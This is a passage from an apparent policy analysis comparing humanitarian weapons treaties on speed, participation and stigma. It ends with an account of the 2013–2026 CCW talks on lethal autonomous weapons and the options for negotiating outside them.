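Saudi Arabia's conduct in Yemen fits his argument. In December 2016, after earlier denials, the Saudi-led coalition admitted that it had dropped British-made cluster bombs and said it would stop using that type. Britain had sold them in the 1980s, long before it joined the ban. The Saudis' denials suggest that they thought being known as users would harm them, although they had accepted no duty to avoid the weapons. The promise was also easy to make, since they had plenty of other bombs.

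### Arms exports

The Arms Trade Treaty is even harder to assess, because it leaves governments to judge each sale. Selection is a serious problem here too, because the European Union's members had been bound by similar export criteria since 2008 and might have refused the same sales without the treaty. In February 2024 a Dutch appeal court ordered the government to stop sending parts for F-35 fighter aircraft to Israel, relying on both the treaty and the European rules. In October 2025 the Dutch supreme court replaced the order with an instruction to reassess the export licence within six weeks. The original order did not stop the Netherlands from sending parts to the United States, which could supply Israel.

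China offers a better test, because it had no comparable obligations before it joined the Arms Trade Treaty in 2020. The following February, Myanmar's army seized power, and it went on to bomb civilians. In *The Billion Dollar Death Trade* (2023), Tom Andrews, the UN's special rapporteur on Myanmar, traced $267 million worth of the military's arms and related supplies to suppliers in China, some of them state-owned, and $406 million worth to Russia, which has not joined the treaty. Some of the goods were raw materials and parts that the treaty may not cover. Even so, China's membership did not stop suppliers there from selling large amounts to a military whose abuses were well documented.

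A proper statistical test would follow sales to the same buyers before and after an exporter joined, and compare them with sales by exporters that stayed out. This is difficult because most of the large exporters in the treaty joined at about the same time and already had strict rules on paper. Neither the United States nor Russia, which are both outside the treaty, has cited it as a reason to refuse a sale.

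### Public opinion and investors

No nuclear-armed state has changed its arsenal because of the nuclear ban, so researchers have looked for effects at an earlier stage, among voters. Survey experiments avoid the selection problem by randomly assigning the information each participant reads, so on average the groups differ only in what they read.

Stephen Herzog, Jonathon Baron and Rebecca Davis Gibbons ran such an experiment on about 1,200 Americans and published it as *Antinormative Messaging, Group Cues, and the Nuclear Ban Treaty* (2022). Most respondents who read only a neutral description wanted the United States to join. Support was lower among those who first read the American government's arguments against the treaty or learned that people like themselves opposed it. The same team surveyed about 1,300 people in Japan, where about three quarters of those who saw no counter-arguments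 favoured joining. Opposing messages reduced support there too, but did not turn most respondents against the treaty.

These results show that support for the ban is broad but weakly held, at least in the United States. Many respondents had probably never thought about the treaty before the survey, and a real campaign to join would expose them to the government's objections for months. Support also depends on how the question is worded. When Michal Onderco and colleagues (2021) gave Dutch respondents a choice of conditions, more of them supported joining together with allies or nuclear-armed states than joining alone. None of these experiments measured whether the treaty's existence makes people less willing to possess or use nuclear weapons, which is what the theory of stigma requires.

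Campaigners from PAX, a Dutch peace organisation, and ICAN found that the number of banks, funds and insurers with substantial stakes in companies that help make nuclear weapons fell from 338 in 2021 to 287 in early 2024. Over the same period, these institutions' total investments in and loans to the companies rose from about $685 billion to about $820 billion. Rising share prices explain part of the increase, and most of these companies also make other things. But the companies did not run short of money, because the remaining investors more than made up for those that left.

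The treaty also did not cause every investor's decision to exclude weapons makers. Norway's state fund, one of the largest investors in the world, began to exclude makers of cluster munitions in 2005 and of nuclear weapons in 2006, before either ban existed. The evidence that a ban affected investment is stronger for cluster munitions, because about ten parties to that ban have gone further and outlawed investment in producers.

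### Stigma or low military value

A rival explanation is that states outside the treaties gave up mines and cluster munitions because they no longer needed them, and would have done so without the treaties. Armies were buying guided weapons, few governments expected a long land war, and the officers whom the ICRC consulted in the 1990s already thought anti-personnel mines had little value.

If states outside a treaty avoided using a weapon because it had little value, they will keep it wherever they expect to need it and use it again when a war makes it useful. If they avoided it because of stigma, some will hold back even when it would help them, or will make a real sacrifice to avoid being seen with it.

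American policy mostly fits the first prediction. The United States stopped laying mines six years before the treaty but kept an exception for Korea, where it expected a mass infantry attack. It gave Ukraine both mines and cluster munitions when a large land war created a need for them. The recent spread of cluster munition production also fits the prediction. SIPRI judges that many states now put military advantage ahead of arms control.

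Textron's decision fits the second prediction better. The company gave up a product that foreign governments still wanted to buy, and it blamed politics rather than a lack of military demand. The decision was also a commercial one about a small line of business, and the American government later turned to an Israeli supplier. So the stigma made the weapon harder to get for a time but did not end demand for it.

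Thailand belongs to the mine ban but not to the cluster munitions ban. In its 2025 border conflict with Cambodia, it used cluster munitions but accused Cambodia of breaching the mine ban by laying mines. Differences between countries cannot explain Thailand's contrasting treatment of the two weapons, though it may have chosen in the 1990s to renounce the one it valued less. Ukraine, which also belongs only to the mine ban, received cluster munitions in July 2023 but did not receive American mines until sixteen months later. Its membership of the mine ban may have contributed to the delay, but so may the limits on mines that Biden had set for the United States in 2022.

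States outside the treaties refrained from using the banned weapons mostly because the weapons had little military value, and they showed less restraint once the weapons became useful again. Stigma has affected manufacture and sales more than use, because companies need export licences and investors, and parties to the bans can make both harder to get. Russia and North Korea, the outside states whose conduct the parties most wanted to change, don't depend on export licences or investors.

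## Speed against participation: the cases compared

States that write a weapons treaty without the great powers usually get a stronger text sooner, but it binds fewer of the states that matter most. The table compares the five treaties on speed and participation. Time to adoption runs from the decision to negotiate (for the test ban, the mandate that the CD agreed in January 1994), and time to entry into force runs from adoption. The great powers here are the United States, Russia, China and India.

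| Treaty | Route | Months from mandate to text | Months from text to entry into force | Great powers missing from the final talks | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmine ban | Free-standing process | 11 | 17 | China; Russia and India only observed; the United States left before the end | Self-reporting; fact-finding missions if a majority of parties agrees |
| Cluster munitions ban | Free-standing process | 15 | 26 | All four | Self-reporting; requests for clarification |
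| Test ban | CD, then a General Assembly vote | About 32 | Not in force after 30 years | None | Monitoring network; on-site inspections once in force |
| Arms Trade Treaty | UN conferences under consensus, then a General Assembly vote | 40 | 21 | None | Self-reporting |
| Nuclear weapons ban | UN conference with voting | 6.5 | 42 | All four | Nuclear safeguards; no authority yet to verify disarmament |

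The three bans negotiated largely without the great powers took 15 months or less, while the two treaties negotiated with them took more than two and a half years. But taking part in negotiations rarely led the powers to join. Of the 20 possible memberships for the four powers across the five treaties, the only actual one is China's in the Arms Trade Treaty.

These figures depend heavily on the starting point. The Arms Trade Treaty took 76 months from the first General Assembly resolution, but only a little over three months from the mandate for the last conference. The nuclear ban took 52 months from the first humanitarian conference in Oslo. Treaties negotiated quickly were not always ratified quickly. The nuclear ban took more than three years to reach fifty ratifications, while the Arms Trade Treaty took about 18 months.

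Verification is weak in four of the five treaties, but leaving the consensus bodies was probably not the main reason. *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) scored 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100 on features such as how much access inspectors get and whether inspections are automatic. The American–Soviet and American–Russian missile treaties scored between 54 and 59. The Biological Weapons Convention scored 19, although the United States and the Soviet Union had led the talks on it. The scores are rough because they came from a two-day research event and depend on weights the team chose. Still, the gap is wide, and the paper gives a plausible explanation, which is that two rivals of similar strength each had the motive and the means to demand inspections of the other.

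### What the cases share

Human Rights Watch (2022) compared the landmine, cluster munitions and nuclear bans in a report urging states to leave the CCW. It credited their success to a purpose agreed in advance, a voting rule, ambitious deadlines and the inclusion of many states and campaigners. All three cases ended in a treaty, so the comparison cannot show which of these features mattered. Adding the test ban and the Arms Trade Treaty makes this slightly easier to judge.

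All five treaties followed the failure of talks that required consensus. For the three weapons bans, the talks failed before anyone had negotiated a text, so supporters had to start almost from nothing. India blocked the nuclear test ban after the drafting was finished, and Iran, North Korea and Syria did the same to the Arms Trade Treaty. Consensus bodies had done nearly all the work on both treaties, and the UN General Assembly then adopted them by vote.

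A small group of governments steered each of the three bans, and seven sponsors launched the Arms Trade Treaty. The test ban had no such core group, and Australia stepped in only at the end.

All five negotiations had a deadline, but its effect depended on the decision rule. Holdouts were under pressure to settle in time if a majority could vote without them. When consensus was required, the deadline helped the objector, as when the United States stopped the Arms Trade Treaty in July 2012 by asking for more time.

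The four bans also had a simple central rule that nobody may use or test the weapon under any circumstances. This left less to bargain over than the Arms Trade Treaty's risk assessments did. But a rule that is the same for everyone cannot accommodate the state that would find it most burdensome.

### Voting or absent opponents

The three fast treaties were negotiated under rules that allowed voting and with few determined opponents in the room, so either factor could explain the speed. Human Rights Watch gives much of the credit to the voting rules. Nobody called a vote at Oslo in 1997 or at Dublin in 2008, but the group argues that the possibility of one kept delegations flexible. It also concedes that the states negotiating the nuclear ban mostly agreed on its aim and scope, so three weeks of final talks were enough. It quotes an Austrian ambassador who named their "high unity of purpose"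 as a key reason for the speed.

There is good evidence that states reach agreement faster when opponents are absent. The nuclear ban's parties reached consensus within a week in December 2026, whereas the CCW's parties spent four years on cluster munitions with the holders of large stockpiles present and adopted nothing. The best evidence for voting comes from the last round of negotiations on the Arms Trade Treaty. All four great powers attended, and the text improved under the threat of a General Assembly vote.

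The most useful case would be a conference that opponents attend even though the majority can outvote them. None of the weapons treaties offers one, since the nuclear-armed states could have attended on those terms in 2017 but stayed away. Outside arms control, the 1998 conference on the International Criminal Court comes close. The United States and China negotiated in Rome for five weeks and then voted against the court's statute, which passed by 120 votes to 7. Preparatory talks had taken more than two years, but the conference itself finished on time with the opponents present.

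The three bans probably moved quickly mainly because their opponents were absent. The voting rule still mattered, because opponents who expect to be outvoted have a reason to stay away. Organisers who choose voting should therefore expect to lose some of the states they most want to include.

A time limit might speed up talks without driving anyone out. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998), James Fearon modelled talks in which states first bargain over a deal and then have to keep it. When states value the future more, the deal is easier to enforce, but they fight harder over its terms because they will have to live with them for longer. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014) tested this idea on a random sample of agreements and found that those without a fixed end date took twice as long to negotiate as those with one.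 Short-term agreements may also deal with easier subjects. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty started with a 25-year term, and its parties made it permanent only in 1995.

### Depth and participation

The usual theory is that states must choose between a demanding treaty and a large membership. *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) gives an influential version of this theory, defining a treaty's depth as how far it makes states change their behaviour, compared with having no treaty. States usually comply with treaties even though few treaties have penalties, and other scholars had taken this as proof that penalties hardly matter. The paper argues instead that states mostly choose treaties that require little change, just as a school orchestra with no time to rehearse plays easy pieces and makes few mistakes.

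In their model, two states that start with tariffs of 100 per cent agree to lower them, and each can punish cheating by raising its tariff again. Two rounds of punishment are enough to sustain a cut of 5 per cent. Even permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the deal. Their examples from arms control fit this pattern. The second American–Soviet agreement on strategic arms, SALT II, left room for the two arsenals to grow by 50 to 70 per cent. The naval treaty of the 1920s, which they call the most ambitious arms control agreement ever, also had the most violations.

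The landmine ban fits this account fairly well. It required little of countries that had no use for mines, and they have kept to it. After 2022 it required much more of Russia's neighbours, and five of them could leave with few consequences because it had no penalties. Downs and colleagues suggested that a treaty might do better by leaving out states that would often be tempted to cheat, because the rest could then set and enforce a higher standard. They did not claim to know whether states face a trade-off between membership and standards.

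In work published in 1994, the economist Scott Barrett asked which treaties are self-enforcing, meaning that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. A state that leaves a pollution treaty saves the whole cost of its own cuts and loses only the benefit of the cuts that others abandon in response. If cooperation is very valuable, the others will largely keep cutting without it, so leaving is tempting. In Barrett's model, therefore, a treaty keeps a large membership mainly when it adds little to what states would have done alone. Barrett later relaxed the model's assumption about rationality in *Consensus Treaties* and found that countries often did better with a "broad but shallow" treaty that all of them joined than with a deep one that only some did.

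Barrett's free-rider problem applies only partly to mines, because a country that clears its own fields gets most of the benefit itself, whatever its neighbours do. The problem applies more strongly to weapons kept for use against a rival, because keeping them becomes more valuable when the rival disarms.

Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, argued that the trade-off exists only if every member must adopt the same policy. If eleven states vote on one pollution limit, they adopt the limit the middle state prefers, so leaving out the six least willing states produces a stricter one. But a treaty can give each state its own limit, as the Kyoto Protocol did for greenhouse gases.

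Gilligan worked through a case with five polluters. Without a treaty, four of them emit one unit each and a reluctant fifth emits two, making six in all. If all five sign, the fifth cuts only to 1.34, but the others cut further in return, and total emissions fall to about 2.2. If the four leave the fifth out, it stays at two and the total is about 3.5, so including the reluctant state produces deeper cuts overall. But the fifth state would be better off staying out while the other four cut. It signs only because the model assumes that one refusal stops the treaty for everybody. The landmine core group could not make that threat, because it had announced that it would go ahead without unwilling states.

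Weapons bans are close to the case in which the trade-off does arise. They set the same limit, zero, for every party, and the landmine ban allows no reservations. In 1997 the United States wanted a longer deferral, which would have been a step towards different limits for different states. A weapon is harder to stigmatise if some parties may keep it, so the other governments had a reason to refuse that does not apply to a pollution treaty.

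Empirical tests give the simple version of the theory limited support. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues examined 211 global environmental treaties in *Is there a “Depth versus Participation” dilemma in international cooperation?* (2013). Treaties with specific obligations had 30 per cent fewer ratifications, other things being equal, while those that offered assistance to all members had 79 per cent more. Monitoring and enforcement clauses made no significant difference, though the researchers admit that many of these clauses may not be applied in practice. Their method also counts each ratification equally, which makes it a poor fit for weapons treaties, since ratification by Russia would matter more to the landmine ban than ratification by a dozen countries without mines.

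Bearce, Chernoff and Eldredge (2021), in *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, studied the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) and its successor, the World Trade Organization. Each increased trade among its members most when it had the fewest members, and the effect shrank as more joined until it was too small to detect. They attribute this to decision-making by consensus, which let each new member block stricter rules or the enforcement of old ones. Other things also changed over those decades, so the cause is less certain than the pattern. If they are right, whether later members get a veto matters more than how many states join at first.

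### A worked example

Whether a narrow ban or a broad, weak rule does more good depends partly on who holds the weapon. Suppose ten states have it, two with 40 per cent of the world's stock each and the other eight with 2.5 per cent each. Suppose also that the harm is additive, so that it falls in proportion to the amount each state gives up.

The eight small holders can ban the weapon among themselves, which removes 20 per cent of the harm. Alternatively, all ten can accept a weak rule that cuts each stock by 30 per cent, which removes 30 per cent. On these figures the weak rule is better. But the ban may also create a stigma that leads the two outsiders to cut their own stocks by some fraction x. The ban then removes 0.2 + 0.8x of the harm, and it beats the weak rule only if

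0.2 + 0.8x > 0.3, that is, if x > 0.125.

The outsiders must therefore cut by more than 12.5 per cent, counting only cuts they would not have made anyway. This cannot be taken for granted, because stigma has so far affected manufacture and sales more than use. The outsiders might even respond by building more. If they expanded by 10 per cent, the ban's total effect would shrink from 20 per cent to 12.

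The weak rule needs the same scrutiny. Suppose the eight small holders cut by 30 per cent, but the two large ones mostly scrap weapons they had already planned to retire. If the rule makes the large holders cut by less than 17.5 per cent beyond those planned retirements, it removes fewer weapons than the ban would even if the ban created no stigma. Critics worried about this in the CCW's draft protocol on cluster munitions.

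States can also adopt both rules. If the eight adopt a full ban and the two large holders accept the 30 per cent cut, the total cut is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3, or 44 per cent. Rejecting the weak rule to protect the stigma achieves a larger cut only if the stigma alone would make the large holders cut by more than 30 per cent. The Oslo states took this risk in 2011. It was greater than in the example, since the large outsiders probably held more than 80 per cent of the world's cluster munitions.

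### When one state can cause the whole harm

The sum works only for additive harm. Some harm is weakest-link harm, which a single unrestrained actor can cause. Suppose the weapon is a contagious pathogen and any state with 1 per cent of the present world stock has enough to start a pandemic. After the ban, two states can still start one. After the weak rule, all ten can, because the small holders keep 1.75 per cent each and the large ones 28 per cent each. Neither agreement makes a pandemic impossible, and the two states outside the ban could still start one after cutting their stocks by 12.5 per cent.

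The agreements may still change how likely the disaster is. If each of the ten states has a 5 per cent chance of causing it in a given year, independently of the others, the total risk that year is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. Under the ban, only two states could still cause the disaster, and the total risk falls to just under 10 per cent. A weak rule that cut each state's chance by 30 per cent, to 3.5 per cent, would leave a total risk of about 30 per cent. On these assumptions the narrow ban is far better, even though its members hold only a fifth of the stock.

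The result reverses if the danger comes mainly from the two large holders. If each of them has a 5 per cent chance of causing a disaster and each of the others has a 0.1 per cent chance, the total risk starts at about 10.5 per cent. The ban lowers it only to 9.8 per cent, and the weak rule to 7.4 per cent. With weakest-link harm, the states that need to join are those most likely to cause the disaster, which may not be those with the largest stocks.

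Landmines are the most additive of the five cases. Each mine threatens the people who walk near it, so clearing one field helps even if the next country's fields stay mined. Military planners, however, compare their stock with that of one particular enemy, which is why Russia's neighbours left a treaty that still does good elsewhere. Cluster munitions are also additive, but the countries that joined the ban held only a small share of them at the start.

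The arms trade falls in between. One supplier's refusal to sell reduces harm only if no rival makes the sale instead. For small arms, one willing seller may be enough to undo the other suppliers' refusals, which is close to a weakest-link problem. Advanced aircraft and their spare parts have few suppliers, so each refusal has more effect.

Nuclear tests cause fallout roughly in proportion to their number. But one country's test can also lead a rival to test. The test ban's negotiators treated this as a weakest-link problem, in which a single holdout can undermine the agreement, by requiring 44 named states to ratify the treaty before it could take effect.

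Nuclear weapons are nearest to the weakest-link end. Cutting the world's roughly 12,000 warheads by 30 per cent would leave more than 8,000, enough to destroy any country. Fewer nuclear-armed states would mean fewer possible sources of a war, but the nuclear ban's parties had no warheads to give up, so in the terms of the example the ban removes 0 + x. Apart from holding its members to their promise not to acquire the weapons, the ban relies only on its influence over outsiders.

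### Bringing outsiders in later

A treaty can open with the willing states and try to attract the rest afterwards, partly through its condition for entry into force. If the treaty needs only a few ratifications, from any states, it can take effect but puts no pressure on the large holders of the weapon. If it needs ratification by a list of named states, each of them can veto its entry into force. Environmental treaties have also used conditions based on shares. The Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, needed ratification by eleven countries that together accounted for two thirds of world consumption of those chemicals. Gilligan notes that the states in it when it took effect in 1989 accounted for 82 per cent.

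In the example of the ten states, it would work well to require that the states joining the treaty hold half the world's stock before it takes effect. The eight small holders would need one of the two large holders to bring the treaty into force, but either would be enough, so neither would have a veto. A large holder might still refuse to join before its rival, and somebody would have to count stocks that governments keep secret.

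Trade measures make it more expensive to stay out of a treaty. The Montreal Protocol barred its parties from trading the controlled chemicals with outsiders. Downs and colleagues point out that most of the early cuts came before the protocol was ratified, which weakens its success as evidence for such measures. They give a better example from shipping. Limits on the oil that tankers could discharge at sea failed for decades. Compliance became almost perfect after a new agreement required special ballast tanks and let ports detain ships without the right certificate, which cost the owner about $20,000 a day.

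Tanker owners could not do without the ports. Parties to a weapons ban rarely have that kind of hold over a great power, which can make its own mines or warheads. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a partial exception, because it restricts trade with non-members in chemicals that also have ordinary industrial uses. American chemical companies, which stood to lose sales if the United States stayed out, urged the Senate to approve it in 1997. Trade measures are therefore most promising where the weapon shares materials or parts with a large civilian industry. Financial assistance, which had a strong effect in the environmental treaties, is likely to attract poor countries but not the great powers.

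States can also begin with a broad, modest treaty and add stricter protocols later. Chacha and Nussipov, in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, argue that a group of states faces the trade-off in its first trade agreement but not in follow-up agreements. The CCW uses this method, but each new protocol needs consensus, so the least willing party controls the pace. Trade negotiators had the same difficulty. Bearce and colleagues note that the GATT's last round took more than eight years and closed only after the United States and the European Community forced the others to accept a result. The great powers wanted the deeper agreement in trade, whereas they have usually resisted it in the weapons talks.

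A treaty can avoid the veto by letting each party decide whether to accept an amendment, but the parties then have different duties. *Treaty amendment procedures*, a survey of environmental agreements, describes a case in which Australia had accepted none of 20 newly controlled substances, India eight and China 11. Such gaps are tolerable if the harm is additive, since every acceptance reduces it, but less so if the harm depends on the weakest link, since the state that declines may be the one that causes it.

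Another option is to make separate deals with the large holders. Thompson and Verdier, in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design*, observe that a single multilateral treaty is wasteful because it offers every state the same terms, however hard it is for each to comply. Tailored bilateral agreements avoid this waste but take more work, because there have to be many of them. With only two large holders, one agreement between them would cover 80 per cent of the stock, and the eight small states could keep their full ban alongside it. The treaties that Wan and colleagues scored highest for verification were bilateral deals between Washington and Moscow. They worked only while both governments wanted them, and the last has now lapsed.

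## Autonomous weapons: consensus talks and the option of leaving them

Governments that want rules on autonomous weapons have not yet chosen among these methods. They have discussed the weapons since 2013 in the CCW, which decides by consensus. In November 2026 they accepted two more years of talks there, with no promise that the result will be binding. They probably have enough votes to negotiate outside the CCW.

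### Thirteen years in the CCW

In 2013 the CCW's parties told their chair to convene informal expert talks, which took place in 2014, 2015 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. A formal Group of Governmental Experts, open to all parties, replaced them in 2017. In 2019 the parties endorsed eleven guiding principles, including that humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons and that humans remain responsible for their use. The principles are not binding and do not prohibit any particular weapon.

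At the review conference of December 2021, Japan, the United States and other countries blocked any move towards binding rules, The Japan Times (2021) reported. The same day, UNA-UK, a British group that supports the United Nations, published a statement in which campaigners blamed the consensus rule and compared the situation to the one that had led to the landmine and cluster munitions treaties. A year later, Human Rights Watch complained in *An Agenda for Action* (2022) that nearly ten years of talks had produced no tangible result. It proposed moving the talks to the General Assembly or to a process independent of the United Nations, according to Common Dreams (2022).

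Governments used parts of both ideas while staying in the CCW. Costa Rica hosted a conference of Latin American and Caribbean states in February 2023, and Austria hosted one for all countries in April 2024. Norway, Mexico and Austria had hosted similar conferences before the nuclear ban. Austria also took the subject to the General Assembly. Neither Costa Rica nor Austria then called treaty negotiations.

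In November 2023 the CCW's parties told the expert group to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". Elements are draft provisions that could later go into a treaty or a political declaration. This was the group's first three-year mandate, and the parties asked it to finish before the end of 2025 if possible, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*. The group's Dutch chair wrote a "rolling text" of elements and kept revising it. In September 2025 Brazil told the group, on behalf of 42 countries, that the text was already a good enough basis for negotiations within the CCW. A year later more than 70 countries agreed, according to *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) by Automated Decision Research, the monitoring arm of the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots.

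The parties did not act on Brazil's statement at their annual meeting in November 2025. They skipped the general debate, set the dates of the 2026 meetings and ended the meeting after 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will.

The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, its chair said later, according to a United Nations transcript, though the session ran into the early hours of the next day. Stop Killer Robots (2026) had urged states in August not to let anyone weaken the text, but Human Rights Watch (2026) found the result "significantly watered down". American and Russian delegates had pushed to delete or dilute provisions that most states supported, Løvold writes. One person familiar with the talks told The Washington Post that it was "death by a thousand paper cuts". Any negotiation based on the agreed elements would therefore begin with concessions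 to two governments that oppose a treaty.

### Votes in the General Assembly

The Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023. A second, adopted in December 2024 by 166 votes to 3 with 15 abstentions (Human Rights Watch, 2024), set up consultations in New York. Officials from 96 countries attended them in May 2025 (Human Rights Watch, 2025). Stop Killer Robots prefers this forum because the more than sixty UN members outside the CCW can take part, and because nobody can stall it by abusing consensus. In December 2024, the Assembly also adopted a broader resolution on military AI, proposed by the Netherlands and South Korea. Only Russia and North Korea voted against it.

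On 29 October 2026 the First Committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons systems". The five opponents were the United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel (Løvold 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The majority had hardly changed since 2024, when only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted no, but the United States, the world's largest military power, had joined the opposition.

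The states that cast the 163 votes were asking for negotiations inside the CCW, not a treaty made without the great powers, and "an instrument" could mean a political declaration. Fewer governments have said they want binding law. Løvold puts the number at 130 worldwide, and Stop Killer Robots counted 98 halfway through the November conference, in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

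### The review conference of November 2026

There were two plans for a protocol before the conference opened. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted a draft within a year. They left the prohibitions open and told negotiators to build on the elements agreed in September. Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was due to chair the committee on the subject, then circulated a slower plan on 23 October. It had five more days of negotiation than the seven states' plan but spread the negotiations over two years.

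| Plan | Time for talks | Intended result |
|---|---|---|
| Seven states | 25 days in 2027 | Draft protocol in 2027 |
| Schialer (Peru) | 15 days in 2027 and 15 in 2028 | Draft protocol by 2028 |
| United States | Five years | Non-binding guidelines |
| Mandate adopted | Two years | An instrument; legal force undecided |

Russia held up the conference before anyone could discuss these plans. On the first morning, 16 November, it blocked the agenda in a dispute over the rights of observers, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Observers at CCW meetings include the ICRC and the campaigners. Farge (2026) reports in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028*, a Reuters article, that some formal meetings were also cancelled because Russia objected to the rules of procedure. The conference lasted only five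 days, so the lost time was a real setback, but only for the states that needed a decision.

The United States then proposed its five-year plan, described in NPR's *Killer robots* (2026). The plan would have ended the talks in 2031 with guidelines that states could ignore. Schialer's plan had started as a concession to opponents of a one-year deadline, but next to the US plan it looked like the middle position.

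The delegates finished after four in the morning on Saturday 21 November. They kept Schialer's two years but dropped the protocol. The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, said the parties "agreed to launch the elaboration of an international instrument" (AFP, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026). If the CCW had decided by a two-thirds majority and all 128 parties had voted, the supporters of binding law would have needed 86 votes. They would have had 98 if every state that the campaigners counted was a party.

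### Progress or collapse

Thöni told reporters that multilateral diplomacy "can still deliver concrete results". *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) includes both the Swiss foreign ministry's description of the mandate as "a significant step forward" for humanitarian disarmament and a much less enthusiastic Swiss news report. According to ABC News, Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, spoke of a "significant achievement" but conceded that one could see the glass as half empty. Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted negotiations on a treaty to begin in 2026.

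Campaigners mostly saw the outcome as a collapse. Stop Killer Robots said the mandate was watered down and offered no clear path to a binding instrument. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, complained that states had agreed just to talk "for the 14th year". The ICRC, which had wanted binding rules within a year, said it regretted the decision. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said technology was moving faster than diplomacy. A diplomat from another country that supports new law told Farge that the outcome was "disappointing but could have been much worse".

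Much of the argument was about the verb. Thöni told AFP that some countries had objected to "negotiate" and settled for "elaborate". But "elaborate" is a normal word for drafting a treaty at the United Nations. In 2009 the General Assembly called the first arms trade conference "to elaborate a legally binding instrument", and the Arms Trade Treaty followed. Losing the words "legally binding" is more serious, because without them the United States can attend every session for two years and then maintain that the group was only ever writing guidelines.

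The new mandate is still a modest improvement on paper over the one from 2023, under which the experts could only formulate elements. They now have to produce an instrument by a fixed date, and they have a text to start from. But the new mandate leaves the veto in place, so the two governments that weakened the elements in September can do the same to the instrument in 2028.

### Three ways forward

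The General Assembly could call a negotiating conference with voting, as it did for nuclear weapons. Human Rights Watch has recommended this since 2022, and Stop Killer Robots asked states for a resolution that would set the goal of negotiating a treaty in 2026. Supporters could almost certainly pass such a resolution. Only five states opposed the October resolution, and if 98 states voted for a new one, opponents would need 50 votes to deny it a two-thirds majority. But more states would oppose a resolution that bypassed the CCW, just as nearly all NATO members opposed the nuclear talks in 2016.

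Timing is a less obvious problem. The CCW's conference opened after early November, when the First Committee usually finishes its work, so unless supporters go directly to the full Assembly, their next regular opportunity is the autumn of 2027. Talks would then start in 2028, just as the CCW's experts are finishing.

**A free-standing conference.** A core group could move faster this way, because it would not need other states' permission. Of the seven states that proposed the one-year plan, all except Panama belonged to the core group for at least one of the treaties on landmines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons. Austria, Ireland and Mexico belonged to all three. If the seven took as long as the two earlier free-standing processes, they could have a treaty 11 to 15 months after deciding to start, well before the end of 2028.

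Farge reports that some observers and former military officers want states to be prepared to consider a process outside the CCW. Governments have been more careful. No state is known to have announced such a process in the two weeks after the conference. In 2006, by contrast, Norway announced its cluster munitions conference before the CCW's delegates had left Geneva. Belgium came closest to a threat in October 2026, when it warned that failure to adopt a treaty mandate "would significantly weaken" confidence in the CCW. The parties then adopted a mandate that Belgium could call either a success or a failure.

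The most important effect of the compromise may be that it makes leaving the CCW harder to justify. In 2006 the CCW offered only a discussion of how existing law applied to cluster munitions, so Norway could easily argue that the forum was useless. In 2026 Russia and the United States conceded just enough to make that argument harder. A government that leaves now has to explain why it could not wait for an instrument that the CCW has promised to write.

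**Waiting until 2028** is the course that all the parties, including the seven, have in effect accepted for now by joining the consensus. The case for it is that the great powers remain in the talks and that two more years may produce a nearly complete draft. If a state then blocks the draft, supporters can take it to the General Assembly, as they did with the test ban and the Arms Trade Treaty. But that has never worked when the United States objected, and it would probably object this time, along with Russia.

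Waiting also gives autonomous weapons time to spread. ICRC (2026) argues that their risks will be far harder to contain once armies have deployed them on a large scale. The ICRC's preferred precedent is the CCW's own protocol on blinding lasers, which the parties agreed in 1995, before armies had widely adopted such lasers. An army that has built its tactics around a weapon has more to lose from a ban, so some governments that support a treaty today may no longer do so in 2028.

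The core group can pursue more than one of these options. A free-standing process begun in 2027 might push the United States towards a real negotiation in the CCW, as the free-standing talks on cluster munitions did in 2007. The CCW negotiation might also end as the one on cluster munitions did, with a weaker text that supporters of a ban refuse to accept.

### How far the landmine comparison holds

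The political situation resembles that of 1997. In November, 98 states backed binding rules, about as many as the 97 that signed the Brussels Declaration before the landmine conference. The core group is experienced and has the ICRC's support. The weapons themselves are much less comparable.

Autonomous weapons are harder to define than landmines because autonomy is a way of operating a weapon, not a type of object. The negotiators of 1997 were able to define a landmine after some argument over the word "primarily". The usual definition of an autonomous weapon also covers the automatic guns that many warships carry to shoot down incoming missiles, which few governments want to ban. Thöni told AFP that the coming talks should sort out which weapons humanitarian law forbids and which it only regulates. The cluster munitions negotiators solved a similar problem with tests that an inspector could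 apply by counting and weighing, but nobody has a comparable test for how much control a human had over an attack.

Compliance is harder to check for the same reason. Suppose a drone finds a vehicle, shows it to an operator and waits for approval before it strikes. A programmer can remove the approval step with an update that doesn't change the drone's appearance, and an inspector who examined the code before the update would not know. Even if the code stayed the same, an operator who approves a hundred targets an hour may be exercising no judgement. States could require armed forces to record each decision, but the army under suspicion would hold the records.

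The mine ban's most solid achievement is the destruction of stockpiles, but a treaty on autonomous weapons would leave little to destroy. Most armies could keep their drones and promise to use them differently. A party that changed its mind during a war could return to autonomous use within hours, while Finland needs until 2028 to start making mines again.

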